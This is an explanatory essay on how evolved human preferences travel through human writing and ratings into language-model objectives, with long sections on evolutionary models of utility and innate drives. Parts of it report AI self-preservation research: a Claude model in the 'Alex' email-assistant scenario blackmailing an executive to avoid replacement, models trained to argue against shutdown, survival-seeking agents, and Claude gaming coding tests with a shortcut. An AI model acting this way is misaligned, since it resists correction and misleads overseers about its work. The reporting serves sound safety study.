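# How evolved human preferences reach the objectives of AI systems

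## From natural selection to a trained model: the chain and its terms

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. Along with facts and grammar, the writing conveys what people like, fear and care about. Many of these preferences are much older than writing. Natural selection shaped them, or at least their basis, in ancestors who had to eat, avoid injury and raise children. When developers train a model on human text and then adjust it according to human ratings, some of these preferences can appear in the model's behaviour.

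The wish not to die illustrates the chain. Animals that fled from predators and backed away from cliff edges left more descendants than animals that did neither, so the dispositions behind this behavior spread. Their descendants inherited feelings such as pain and fear, which a human child has before it has any idea of death. That idea comes later and brings attitudes that the feelings alone do not contain. Adults make wills, buy life insurance, and occasionally choose to die for a country or a child. The novels, memoirs and war reports they write are full of people trying to stay alive. A model will predict how such a story continues more accurately if it assigns a high probability to a drowning man grabbing a rope.

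Developers and the people who rate answers for them then decide what to encourage. A rater who marks down a chatbot's plea for its own life slightly discourages the preference for survival. Anthropic discourages it as policy. In its constitution for Claude, the document describing the character it hopes to produce, Anthropic warns against carrying over "humanlike anxieties about self-continuity" unexamined. Training can also encourage the preference. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models to treat their continued operation as worth preserving, and the models then argued against shutdown because it would destroy unfinished work.

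Written out, the chain looks like this:

fitness → inborn reward → adult values → text and ratings → learned objective

Each step in the chain loses or adds something. Fitness is success in leaving descendants, which hardly anyone desires as such. People inherit inborn reward, the signals such as pain and pleasure that a brain uses to train itself. A growing child turns those signals into adult values with a great deal of help from parents, language and custom, so someone who screamed with hunger as a baby may fast for religious reasons at forty. Adults put only part of what they value into words, and writing has its own biases. Fiction, for example, contains far more murder than ordinary life and far less routine. When adults rate a chatbot's answers, they add other preferences, such as a liking for being told they are right.

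The learned objective is whatever the trained system's behaviour steers towards, and it can include things no human ancestor wanted. In *The Persona Selection Model*, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report starting Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about a secret goal. The model completed it with "making paperclips", the stock goal of machines in stories about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged that goal, so the stories are the likely source. They also point out that characters who are comfortable with being turned off seldom appear in fiction.

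### Fitness, proxies and mismatch

Natural selection occurs when organisms of a species differ from one another, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Over many generations, the variants that leave more offspring become common, without any planning or foresight. An organism's *fitness* is its expected success in leaving descendants, counting copies of its genes in relatives. Fitness is defined by expected rather than actual success because a well-adapted animal may still die young in a lightning strike. It includes relatives because a full sibling shares, on average, half of one's genes by descent, so a disposition to feed a hungry sister can spread even when the feeder has fewer offspring as a result.

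Animals can't foresee their descendants and plan for them, so selection works through *proxies*, which an organism pursues in place of the things they usually accompany, as it pursues sweetness in place of calories. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", a term from Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its sense of taste prevents a mistake that selection would otherwise have weeded out by letting the poison kill the animal. More elaborate selectors build on simpler ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and if the animal can also imagine that pain, it can walk around the bush instead.

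Proxies sometimes fail, as when a sweet fruit is poisonous. Heylighen holds that selection weeds out organisms that make such mistakes systematically. But selection takes generations, and it acts only under the conditions that prevail at the time. An evolved preference fits its *ancestral environment*, the conditions in which selection favoured it. When those conditions change faster than selection can respond, the preference may stop promoting fitness, which biologists call *mismatch*. For example, a craving for sugar helped when sugar came from occasional fruit and honey, but it does harm now that supermarkets make sugar abundant.

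Claude gives the same explanation. Marks and colleagues quote Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to the question of why humans crave sugar, which is a standard account of scarce calories, the brain's reward system and the mismatch with the modern environment. The answer refers throughout to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", though Claude has neither, because Claude learned both the biology and the pronoun from text written by humans.

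An *evolved preference* is a human liking, aversion or concern whose basis natural selection shaped. The term does not imply that selection fixed the preference's final form, and the evolutionary explanation for any given preference could be wrong. Even *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay that aims to define human values using evolutionary psychology, acknowledges that the field's hypotheses are easier to propose than to test. The explanation for the fear of injury is about as secure as such explanations get, while the one for a taste in landscape painting is much less certain.

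### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In *pretraining*, developers run the model through books, news articles, code and forum threads and have it predict each next token. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows large as *p* approaches 0. An algorithm makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the average penalty. Repeating this across the whole collection produces a *base model*.

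Predicting text well takes more than grammar, since a model needs some ability to multiply to continue the worked solution of 347 × 28. Marks and colleagues make the same point with a short story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. Continuing the story sensibly requires some understanding of what Linda and David each want. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model can produce text as *personas*. A base model can produce a vast number of them, including real people, invented people and fictional robots, and the human ones have human aims.

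That range makes a base model an awkward product, so developers narrow it in *post-training*. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that OpenAI's models are meant to play a single participant in a conversation, the assistant, although a language model can continue any text. One standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Raters compare answers to the same question and say which they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score any answer, with higher scores for the sort that raters pick. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. No person sees most of the answers scored in this last step, so the reward model is a proxy for the raters, much as sweetness is a proxy for calories.

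Developers have since added reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass a set of tests. Human taste has little effect on these scores beyond the choice of tasks. A model can still score well without doing what the task was meant to require. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* describes a case in which Claude had to write a function that added up numbers within an impossible time limit. Claude noticed that all the tests shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed them without solving the general problem. It is an open question how far this kind of training might eventually overwrite what a model learned in pretraining. A comment on the forum LessWrong, under *The persona selection model*, cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which reinforcement learning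 comes to use more computing power than pretraining and distorts the model's existing persona.

The term "learned objective" is needed because a model can learn to pursue something other than what the training rewarded, even when the developer knows exactly what that was. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a toy case. An agent learns to navigate mazes and receives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze the doors happen to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things will earn identical scores, so the developer cannot tell from the scores which one the training has produced. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first agent will head for the doors and the second for the red objects.

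Hubinger and colleagues call the rewarded criterion the *base objective*. If the trained system itself searches for good options, the criterion it uses in the search is its *mesa-objective*. Its *behavioural objective* is what its behaviour appears to optimise. The learned objective is closest to the behavioural objective, and the term leaves open whether anything inside the system represents a goal. But any object has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense; in their example, a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

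### Two uses of evolution

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, use evolution for two purposes. One is as a comparison for training. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, note that evolution selected for fitness but produced brains with objectives of their own. People mostly do not care how common their genes are, and some decide to have no children. A training process might likewise select for one thing and produce a system that pursues another. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call this an evocative analogy that they do not expect to survive intense scrutiny.

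Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (the "turn" is a feared sudden jump in AI capabilities), argues that each person learns afresh in their own lifetime, from reward signals and prediction errors, so evolution did not train people in one environment and then release them into another. On Pope's rough figures, at two updates a second over twenty years, a single brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each small step that natural selection makes in the genes. A modern person and an ancestral one are therefore two different training runs, and the difference in their behaviour is weak evidence of how one trained AI will act in new surroundings. Pope also concludes that evolution should not be used in AI forecasting at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard, applied evenly, would rule out most arguments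 that reason from one class of cases to another. The objection seems right against the blanket ban, but it does not affect the narrower point about learning within a lifetime.

The other use treats evolution as the source of the values in the data, and how evolved preferences reach AI systems is a question of this kind. It doesn't depend on whether training resembles evolution, because the people who wrote the text and gave the ratings evolved either way. Pope's argument is compatible with this use and explains one step in it, since inborn reward becomes adult values through learning from reward signals within a lifetime.

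*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) is a clear instance of the second use. Models in a simulated world showed survival-oriented behaviour although nobody had given them survival as an objective. The paper attributes this to human writing, which it describes as carrying survival heuristics "refined through evolutionary history". The simulation alone can't show whether that explanation is right, because gathering energy is also a sensible thing to do in a world where agents need it.

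The two uses are easy to confuse, partly because both involve proxies and gaps between what a process selects for and what it produces, and partly because the same works often contain both. Heylighen likens reinforcement learning to evolution's trial and error and, in the same paper, says that language models absorb human values from text. The paper also argues that AI has no inner drive to survive or dominate, since natural selection never shaped it. It is true that natural selection didn't shape AI, but a preference that evolved in humans might still reach a machine through human writing. Heylighen allows for this by attributing "acquired preferences" to AI but not "inherent values", which leaves open whether an acquired preference can do the same damage as an inherent one. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* separates the two uses more clearly. It rejects the argument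 that "training is a bit like evolution" but still expects a base model to reproduce the human survival instinct, because that instinct appears throughout the training text.

### What "carrying over" can mean

Saying that a preference has carried over from people to a model may mean that the model can *describe* the preference, *acts on* it in some roles, or *pursues* it across situations. These are very different claims, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

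Describing a preference is the weakest of these. A model that explains why people fear death, or writes a convincing deathbed scene, has learned something about people, but this doesn't show what it will do when someone proposes to switch it off. A model's first-person talk can also be description. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that longer prompts increased the language of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models, while more constrained prompts reduced it in most. The paper interprets this as an echo of how humans talk about survival, and a preference that varies with prompt length does look more like a habit of speech than an aim.

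Acting on a preference in a role goes further, because something now happens as a result. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), the team behind Anthropic's study of emotion concepts, identified patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to particular emotions. By Anthropic's account, the patterns come from pretraining, and they mostly track whichever character the text concerns at that moment. In one test the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, who learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "desperate" pattern the rate went up, and when they strengthened "calm" it went down. (The released model rarely does this.)

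So a representation learned from human text can affect a model's behaviour. It is less clear whether it plays the same role as desperation in an animal, and *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) challenges the label "functional emotions" on that ground. There is also a dispute about whether such behaviour copies human fear at all. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that it can be a side effect of pursuing any goal competently.

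It also matters whether a preference belongs to the model or to a character the model produces. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* compares a base model to a stage on which animated figures act as if they wanted to survive, though the stage itself has no such wish. If that is right, the desperation belongs to Alex and not to the model, and a different character in the same model might accept replacement without protest.

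If a model pursues a preference across situations, the same preference should appear under different roles, wordings and stakes. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* illustrates how to test for this. Its models learned self-preservation from single exchanges and then faced 36 new scenarios of up to eight turns each. A second model conducted each conversation, and a third scored the transcript from 1 to 10. The preference extended to the new scenarios, most strongly in models whose training answers had given them a personal stake in continuing. In one transcript that scored 8, the model openly argued for staying in operation, without refusal or deception. The researchers instilled the preference deliberately, so the result shows that later training can spread it widely but leaves open how far human text alone would spread it.

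Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behavior comes from the character it plays, or whether the underlying network could have aims of its own. If it all comes from the character, developers can change a preference inherited from humans by changing the character, for instance by adding stories to the training text about machines that don't mind being turned off. An aim of the network's own might survive such training, and it need not resemble anything a human ancestor wanted.

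## How natural selection turns fitness into preferences

The first step in the chain runs from fitness to inborn reward. People want food, warmth and the good opinion of their neighbours for their own sake. Economists call a measure of how much someone wants each possible outcome a *utility function*, and a few have asked why the human one contains so many things besides offspring. A clever enough animal that wanted only descendants would still eat, keep warm and stay on good terms with its group, because it would see that these things lead to descendants. It would also stop eating when more food no longer helped it have descendants.

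### Why people don't simply want descendants

One problem is that an animal has too few offspring to learn from. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, points out that an animal that judged its foods by the number of young that followed would be drawing conclusions from a tiny sample. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a numerical example. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. If an individual tries each option once, it then commits permanently to the one that did better, or tosses a coin to choose if they tie. A does better with probability 4/9 and ties with probability 4/9, so the individual settles on A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and on B, the worse option, with probability 1/3.

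An individual born with a liking for A never makes this mistake. It averages 5/3 offspring, while the experimenter averages 14/9 once it has committed to an option. Over enough generations, that difference determines which type survives. The inborn liking reflects the experience of a great many ancestors, which is more than one individual could gather in a lifetime.

Robson compares this with Deep Blue, the chess computer. Deep Blue could not follow every line of play to checkmate, so it looked some moves ahead and scored the positions it found there by which pieces remained and where they stood. A rook has no value once the game is over, but a program that scores rooks sensibly will beat one that evaluates only the final result. In this analogy, a full stomach corresponds to a rook. Scores also take little memory to store. An animal choosing among 100 possible meals could in principle inherit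 a separate instinct for each of the 4,950 pairs, but 100 numbers and a rule to take the higher one would guide the same choices.

The other problem is that no animal fully understands the causes and probabilities at work in its world. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that wanting only descendants would be best for a creature that did. Selection can easily make each generation like carrots a little more or a little less, however carrots affect survival. It is far harder for selection to build in knowledge of vitamin A and of what a shortage does to a pregnancy.

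In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an individual accepts or refuses an option, such as a risky meal. Accepting leads to success (living long enough to reproduce) with probability *p*, and refusing leads to success with probability *q*. The individual has a noisy impression of each probability and interprets all such impressions by the same rule, even though some are more trustworthy than others. Success is worth 1 to the individual, and selection can also attach a bonus to accepting itself. They prove that the best bonus is zero only if the two options really are equally good, on average, in the cases where they *look* equally good to the individual.

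That condition fails easily. Suppose *q* is always 1/3, but the individual's impression of it is pure noise between 0 and 1. Suppose also that *p* varies evenly over the same range and the individual sees it exactly. When *p* and *q* look equal, eating is actually better by 1/6 on average. The best bonus here is 1/3, so the individual should eat even when refusing looks somewhat safer.

The pleasure in an act is therefore a poor guide to the act's importance. Pleasure corrects the mistakes people would otherwise make in close decisions. An act could be vital to reproduction and need no pleasure of its own if people already saw where it led and wanted that result. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of courtship. Someone who likes sex and knows what tends to precede it needs no separate taste for courting. At the other extreme, a person's own judgement about some acts is almost useless.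 Blinking is partly under voluntary control, but the urge to blink becomes too strong to resist within seconds, presumably because people hardly ever have good evidence that they should stop blinking.

### Nature's signal and the individual's

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, turn this division of knowledge into an exact model. They treat Nature as a player who picks a utility function for each individual. Nature's choice is a metaphor for the outcome of a long process in which people with better utility functions left more descendants.

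The best action depends on the state of the world, σ. Nature has a signal about this state, *s*, which stands for what has held true over evolutionary time, for instance that fatty food is a rich source of energy. The individual isn't born knowing *s* but has a different signal, *t*, made up of local facts that Nature can't observe, such as where the prey is this morning, how strong it looks, and what else there is to eat.

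A desire for offspring would not be enough to guide people, because they are not born knowing what helps them have healthy children. No one is born knowing, for example, that a mate's immune system affects the children's health. People do seem to like the smell of mates whose immune systems suit their own, which leads them toward such mates without that knowledge. In principle, natural selection could also specify the right act for every possible local circumstance and reward only that act, but the result would be an automaton with an immense list of instructions. Human tastes work a little like this (a cold drink is pleasant to someone overheated, a hot one to someone chilled), but people mostly draw conclusions from what they see and adjust.

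Rayo and Robson therefore study a third arrangement, in which *s* shapes the individual's tastes and the individual uses *t* to choose the action that best satisfies them. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, some utility function of this kind leads the individual to exactly the action that someone who knew both signals would choose. This function is fitness plus a correction that depends on the action and *s*.

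The simplest case shows how the correction works. Let fitness be *y* = −(*x* − σ)², where *x* is the action. The best possible result is 0, and fitness falls with the square of the error. Each signal equals σ plus random error, with variance *v*ₛ for Nature's signal and *v*ₜ for the individual's. Someone who had both signals would take an average, weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

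*x*\* = λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*, where λ = (1/*v*ₛ) / (1/*v*ₛ + 1/*v*ₜ)

The utility function that produces this choice in someone who has only *t* is

*U* = *y* − (λ/(1 − λ)) (*x* − *s*)²

The second term is a dislike of straying from *s*, and it grows stronger as Nature's signal becomes more precise relative to the individual's.

Let *x* be the number of baskets of food that someone stores for the winter. Nature's signal has variance 1 and the individual's has variance 4, so λ = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and the weight on the second term is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Over the generations about ten baskets has been right, so *s* = 10. This year local signs of a hard winter suggest twenty, so *t* = 20. The individual maximises −(*x* − 20)² − 4(*x* − 10)² and stores 12 baskets, which is also the weighted average, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. The individual does not know *s* or consciously calculate any of this, but feels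 after ten baskets or so that this is plenty and the work has become a chore.

As long as the world stays the same, the built-in taste improves fitness. Someone with the taste loses 0.8 in fitness on average, compared with 4 for someone who relies only on local signs and 1 for someone who ignores the signs and always stores ten.

The weight can differ from one danger to the next. Rayo and Robson describe a hiker crossing Baffin Island who worries much more about polar bears than about rivers, though rivers are the greater danger over the whole trek because there are so many to cross. The hiker seldom has a good reason to walk up to a large animal with fangs, so a strong inborn fear does little harm. The hiker often has good reasons to cross a river, so the hiker's own judgement has more influence on that decision.

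By the same reasoning, people have an interest in what their neighbours do. If a neighbour chose first, their store of food contains information about the winter that the second person lacks. With the numbers above, each extra basket next door should lead the second person to store an extra 5/6 of a basket. Without any signal from Nature, the figure would be only 1/2, because the neighbour's choice would then reflect only one person's local signs. Rayo and Robson connect this with experiments by Cook and Mineka on rhesus monkeys, which have no inborn fear of snakes but quickly learn to fear them by watching another monkey react to them with fear. Teaching them to fear flowers this way is much harder.

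This accounts for a wish to keep up with the neighbours, which is part of what people mean by caring about status, but not for a wish to be *above* them. Robson thought in 2001 that no definitive account of the concern for status had yet appeared, and Rayo and Robson call their own treatment a sketch.

### What happens when the world changes

Now suppose winters have become permanently longer and the right number of baskets is 20. The individual still stores 12 and loses (20 − 12)² = 64. Someone with no inborn preference who followed the local signs would store 20 and lose nothing.

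This is the simplest form of mismatch, and better information doesn't fix it, a point that the usual examples of sugar and fat can obscure. Suppose a forecaster convinces the individual beyond doubt that 20 baskets is the right number for surviving the winter. By the individual's own utility function, storing 12 baskets still scores −64 − 16 = −80, while storing 20 scores 0 − 400 = −400. The individual has no false belief to correct and still prefers to store 12.

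In the old environment, the two signals would differ by ten or more less than once in a hundred thousand times, so a statistician who could see both would conclude that *s* was out of date. But the individual can't see *s*, which exists only as a taste, and a taste doesn't show when it was formed. Only selection could shift the taste, and that takes generations.

The model also implies that the preferences that were most reliable in the past do the most damage when conditions change. If the two signals had been equally precise, the individual would have stored 15 baskets and lost 25. The individual lost 64 instead because ten baskets had been such a safe guide that the taste for ten became very strong.

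Rayo and Robson's example of changed conditions is contraception. Before it existed, a strong desire for sex worked well enough to produce children. They also cite the *demographic transition*, the period in which incomes rose and birth rates fell, as dramatic evidence that people will give up expected offspring for other goods. But their *y* counts offspring adjusted for quality, and parents who have two children and spend heavily on both might in principle end up with as many descendants as parents who have six. Falling birth rates therefore show mismatch only if smaller families also lead to fewer descendants later on. People who use contraception to have no children at all are much stronger evidence of mismatch.

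Not every self-defeating desire comes from mismatch. Samuelson and Swinkels discuss dinner guests who can't leave a bowl of cashews alone before the meal, although they would happily leave the same cashews in the pantry. They argue that a well-designed preference should behave this way. An ancestor who judged a hunting trip too dangerous was probably right, since the hunter could see the conditions. An ancestor who judged that food was plentiful enough to pass up a steak already in hand was much less likely to be right, because even a long run of good years is weak evidence about famine next year. One fixed value for steak can't suit both decisions, but a moderate liking for steak combined with a pang at leaving a visible steak uneaten can. The inner conflict is a side effect of the pang, and people would have felt it in the ancestral environment too. The difference now is that food is in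 view for most of the day and the famine doesn't come.

### Searching for good rewards by computer

Rayo and Robson's theorem is about an individual who makes one choice and reasons perfectly from the evidence. Real animals have to learn, and they die before they finish learning. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues used a simulation to find which inborn rewards serve a learner best.

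Their simulated animal lives on a 6 × 6 grid, which walls divide into four rooms. Two of the four corners contain a box. When the animal opens a box, the box stays half-open for one step, and the animal must eat in that step or the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Every meal adds 1 to the animal's fitness. The animal starts out knowing nothing and learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, so its behaviour depends on what it finds rewarding. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. Each one assigned a reward value to every combination of the animal's state (hungry or fed) and the boxes' states (open, half-open or closed). They averaged each function's results over 200 sampled environments, with the boxes in different corners.

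In the more interesting version, the animal lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so an animal rewarded only for eating had nothing to learn from in its youth. The best reward function gave the animal 0.5 or 0.3 for having eaten, depending on the boxes, and −0.05 for being hungry, but only −0.01 for being hungry beside a box it had just opened. It encouraged opening boxes only by making the penalty for hunger smaller. (When the boxes held food from the start, the best function gave a positive reward of 0.1 or 0.2 instead.) The smaller penalty was enough to make the animals spend their youth running from box to box and opening them, which an observer would surely call play, and they were ready when the food arrived. Animals with the best reward function based on eating alone still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

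The winner's advantage over reward for eating alone proves little, because reward for eating alone was among the 54,000 candidates and the winner could not have done worse. The researchers also chose to let rewards depend on the state of the boxes, and a search can only find proxies among the features it is given. It is more informative to see which proxy won and how delicate the balance was between opening boxes and eating. Some reward functions made the animals open boxes even more often, but those animals ate less because they didn't stop to eat the food.

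The gap was far larger in a second experiment. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, which was visible only once the bird reached it. Each time the bird ate, a new worm appeared at the end of a different corridor. The table shows the average number of worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps.

| What the bird found rewarding | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
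| Eating, plus doing what it had not done lately | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did worse than one rewarded for nothing. It planned its route using a model of the world that kept predicting worms where it had found them before, so it got stuck there. The best reward function gave novelty a weight of 0.99 and eating a weight of 0.15. Curiosity made up for a defect in the bird's understanding, much as the bonus for eating does in Samuelson and Swinkels' model. But Singh and colleagues accept that an animal in the boxes world could manage on a reward for fitness alone if it learned well enough and lived long enough in a stable environment.

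*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives a clear example of a means becoming an end. Its simulated animal needs food for fitness and cannot eat while thirsty, but water itself adds nothing to fitness. Every reward function that produced more fitness than the best one based on eating alone also penalized thirst, so the animal wanted water for its own sake. The best penalty was small, about 0.04, and the advantage disappeared outside a narrow range. When the penalty was too large, the animal drank enough but ate too little.

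In all of these experiments, the researchers ran the search themselves and kept the best result. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024), births and deaths determined which rewards were passed on. The simulated creatures burn energy as they move and regain it by eating. Hungry ones are more likely to die, and well-fed ones are more likely to have a child, which inherits its parent's reward weights with small random changes. The weights began near zero, but after 300 to 400 generations nearly all the creatures in all five runs found food rewarding. Selection can therefore produce a sensible proxy for fitness without anyone picking the winners.

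In three runs the creatures evolved a slight dislike of movement, as one would expect when moving uses energy, but in the other two they evolved a strong liking for it. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a love of moving gets newborns exploring before their first meal, though it wastes energy later on. When they made food very easy to find, the reward for it stayed just above zero, apparently because creatures with little appetite survived well anyway. A species' preferences therefore depend on chance and on what was scarce, as well as on what improves fitness. This is one reason to be wary of deducing what people must want from what would have helped their ancestors.

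### One utility function or many selectors

Heylighen, following Donald Campbell, denies that organisms add everything up into one number, as the models so far do. Campbell's vicarious selectors, the internal stand-ins for natural selection, form a nested hierarchy that starts with the membrane of a cell, which lets some molecules in and keeps others out. Another selector makes a bacterium change direction when food thins out. Animals add taste, pain, hormones and an immune system, and people add beliefs and social norms. The selectors are partly independent of one another, and on Heylighen's account conflicts between them are resolved more as in a discussion than by adding up a score.

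Vromen also doubts Robson's account of a hard-wired utility function, arguing in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that it ignores useful distinctions from other work on evolution.

Heylighen is right about much of the body. An immune cell attacks a bacterium whether or not the person is hungry or lonely. Even within the brain, feeling and reasoning can operate separately. Robson describes an experiment by Bechara and colleagues in which people drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Healthy players began to avoid the bad decks before they could say why. Players with damage to a particular part of the frontal lobes kept drawing from them even after they understood that they were losing.

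But a thirsty antelope that sees a lion beside the waterhole must weigh its thirst against its fear to decide whether to drink. There is some evidence that the brain uses a common scale for such choices. Robson cites recordings by Tremblay and Schultz from the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys, a region behind the eyes, where many neurons fired more for whichever of two rewards the monkey preferred. The scale was relative, so a middling reward produced strong activity next to a worse one and weak activity next to a better one. Robson suggests that this is a sensible way to use an instrument of limited sensitivity, just as one sets the range of a voltmeter before taking a reading. Robson and Robalino go further and treat utility as a real quantity of brain activity that drives choices.

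A utility function can look a lot like Campbell's bundle if it has many parts that each respond to their own cue. In Rayo and Robson's theorem, the correction to fitness is a sum of separate terms, one for each kind of action, and in their worked example with two actions each term has its own λ. Samuelson and Swinkels add terms that switch on only when the cashews are in sight. It is still disputed whether people trade the parts off against each other at steady rates. If they don't, there is no single human utility function to write down.

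On either account, evolved preferences are not for fitness itself. Although fitness, *y*, appears in Rayo and Robson's formula, they point out that it results from the action and the state of the world, so the same utility function can be written without it. Our ancestors also could not have used fitness as a guide because, as Robson argues, offspring were too few and came too late. Selection could attach rewards only to things the senses or the brain could detect at the time, such as sweetness, warmth on the skin or an approving face.

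Even parental love, the preference closest to fitness, depends on cues of this kind, which is why adoptive parents can love a child who carries none of their genes. Newborns inherit these cue-based likes and dislikes, which experience and upbringing then shape. People have no separate desire for fitness that corrects their preferences when a cue no longer tracks it, so a couple who use contraception all their lives may not feel that they are missing anything.

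## How inborn drives become an adult's values

Adults worry about things like a sister's divorce or the size of a pension. They had to learn what divorces and pensions are, and the genes that built their brains are far older than either. So the signals a brain inherits must somehow become linked to ideas it learns later, and researchers disagree about how.

### Why genes can't point at a concept

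In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that genes cannot directly make anyone afraid of death. Turner starts with the problem of a developer who wants an AI to care about trees. The trained AI will probably represent trees somewhere in its parameters, but nobody can say where before training. The developer therefore can't write a program in advance that looks up how many trees the AI believes there are and rewards it accordingly.

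The same difficulty arises with genes and the brain. When a child learns the concept of death, the neurons whose connections store it differ from person to person. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, adds in a reply to one of Turner's critics that some cultures might have two concepts of death where others have one. To make the thought of death frightening by direct wiring, genes would have to specify a link from the neurons that store the concept to the circuits that produce fear. They can't, because which neurons will store it isn't settled until the child learns it. Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts about one's family, about cheating on a partner and about who has higher status.

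The argument is compatible with detectors attached to the senses. For example, the cells that carry signals out of the eye are in the same place in everybody, so genes could build a circuit there that responds to a baby's face and triggers a reward.

Learned concepts may also settle in roughly the same place in everybody. Turner replies that people born blind have a very different layout of brain areas, so a circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet blind people care about others. This is a good argument against one kind of detector, but Turner admits that there could be others. Turner guessed that the chance that genes reach several interesting kinds of thought was under 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

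In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022) objects that the argument proves too much, because genes have no access to a finished spine or inner ear either. Genetic variants that happened to build better ones spread, and he says the same could be true of values. Pope and Turner replied that they were describing a limit on mechanisms, much as chemistry limits what a cell can do. Their reply is more convincing, since a spine doesn't need to connect to something whose position depends on what its owner has learned. But selection would keep any indirect method that worked, and so far the argument rules out only the direct one.

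### Indirect routes

Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, nearly always its mother, and then follows it around. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022) sketches how this could work. In this account, a crude inborn detector responds to anything vaguely like a mother. During those few hours, its signal trains a second circuit to recognise whatever is in view, and then the training stops permanently. The second circuit has now learned what one particular goose looks like. Genes determine where its output goes, so it can trigger a reward whenever the gosling is close to her. If the mother is missing, goslings will imprint on a boot or a box, as we would expect if the inborn detector is crude.

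A comment on Turner's essay extends the idea to human jealousy. Attraction first fixes someone's attention on one person. Inborn detectors for smiles, laughter and eye contact then respond when that person shows an interest in somebody else, and the idea of a rival is learned from those moments. Turner objects that imprinting depends on things the eye can detect, so it isn't an example of an inaccessible concept. Turner also can't think of a cue that would track "someone is cheating me" closely enough to explain how much people care about punishing cheats. Both sides accept that crude detectors guide learning, but they disagree about how abstract the learned concepts can be.

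Another route is *prepared learning*, in which an animal is born without a fear but ready to acquire it. Cook and Mineka's rhesus monkeys, for example, learned to fear snakes much more readily than flowers. The readiness might lie in the fear system. According to another comment on the essay, recent research points to the eyes and visual system instead. Animals pay extra attention to snakelike shapes, so when something frightens them, they are more likely to attach the fear to a snake than to a flower. That would need only a detector for shapes, which Turner's argument permits. Both explanations predict that the monkeys would learn to fear snakes faster, so this result can't show which one is right.

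A visual detector stops responding when its target is out of sight. Byrnes (2025) illustrates this weakness in *Social drives 1* with someone who sees a big spider and closes their eyes. If the unpleasant signal came from the detector alone, people would soon learn to get rid of it by shutting their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain also learns to predict the detector's response, and that this prediction can trigger the unpleasant signal by itself. The thought of a spider behind the wardrobe can trigger it because that thought has enough in common with the sight of a spider. If Byrnes is right, an inborn reward can be triggered by things that a person only believes or imagines, and the genes still don't need to locate any concept.

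Bodily signals may also help turn inborn drives into values. Circuits that control hunger and alarm evolved long before the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. One of Turner's critics argues that the cortex learned to predict the activity of these circuits. For example, thinking about an armed stranger can make the heart race. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but wanted evidence that it gives genes access to abstract ideas.

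### Four accounts of adult values

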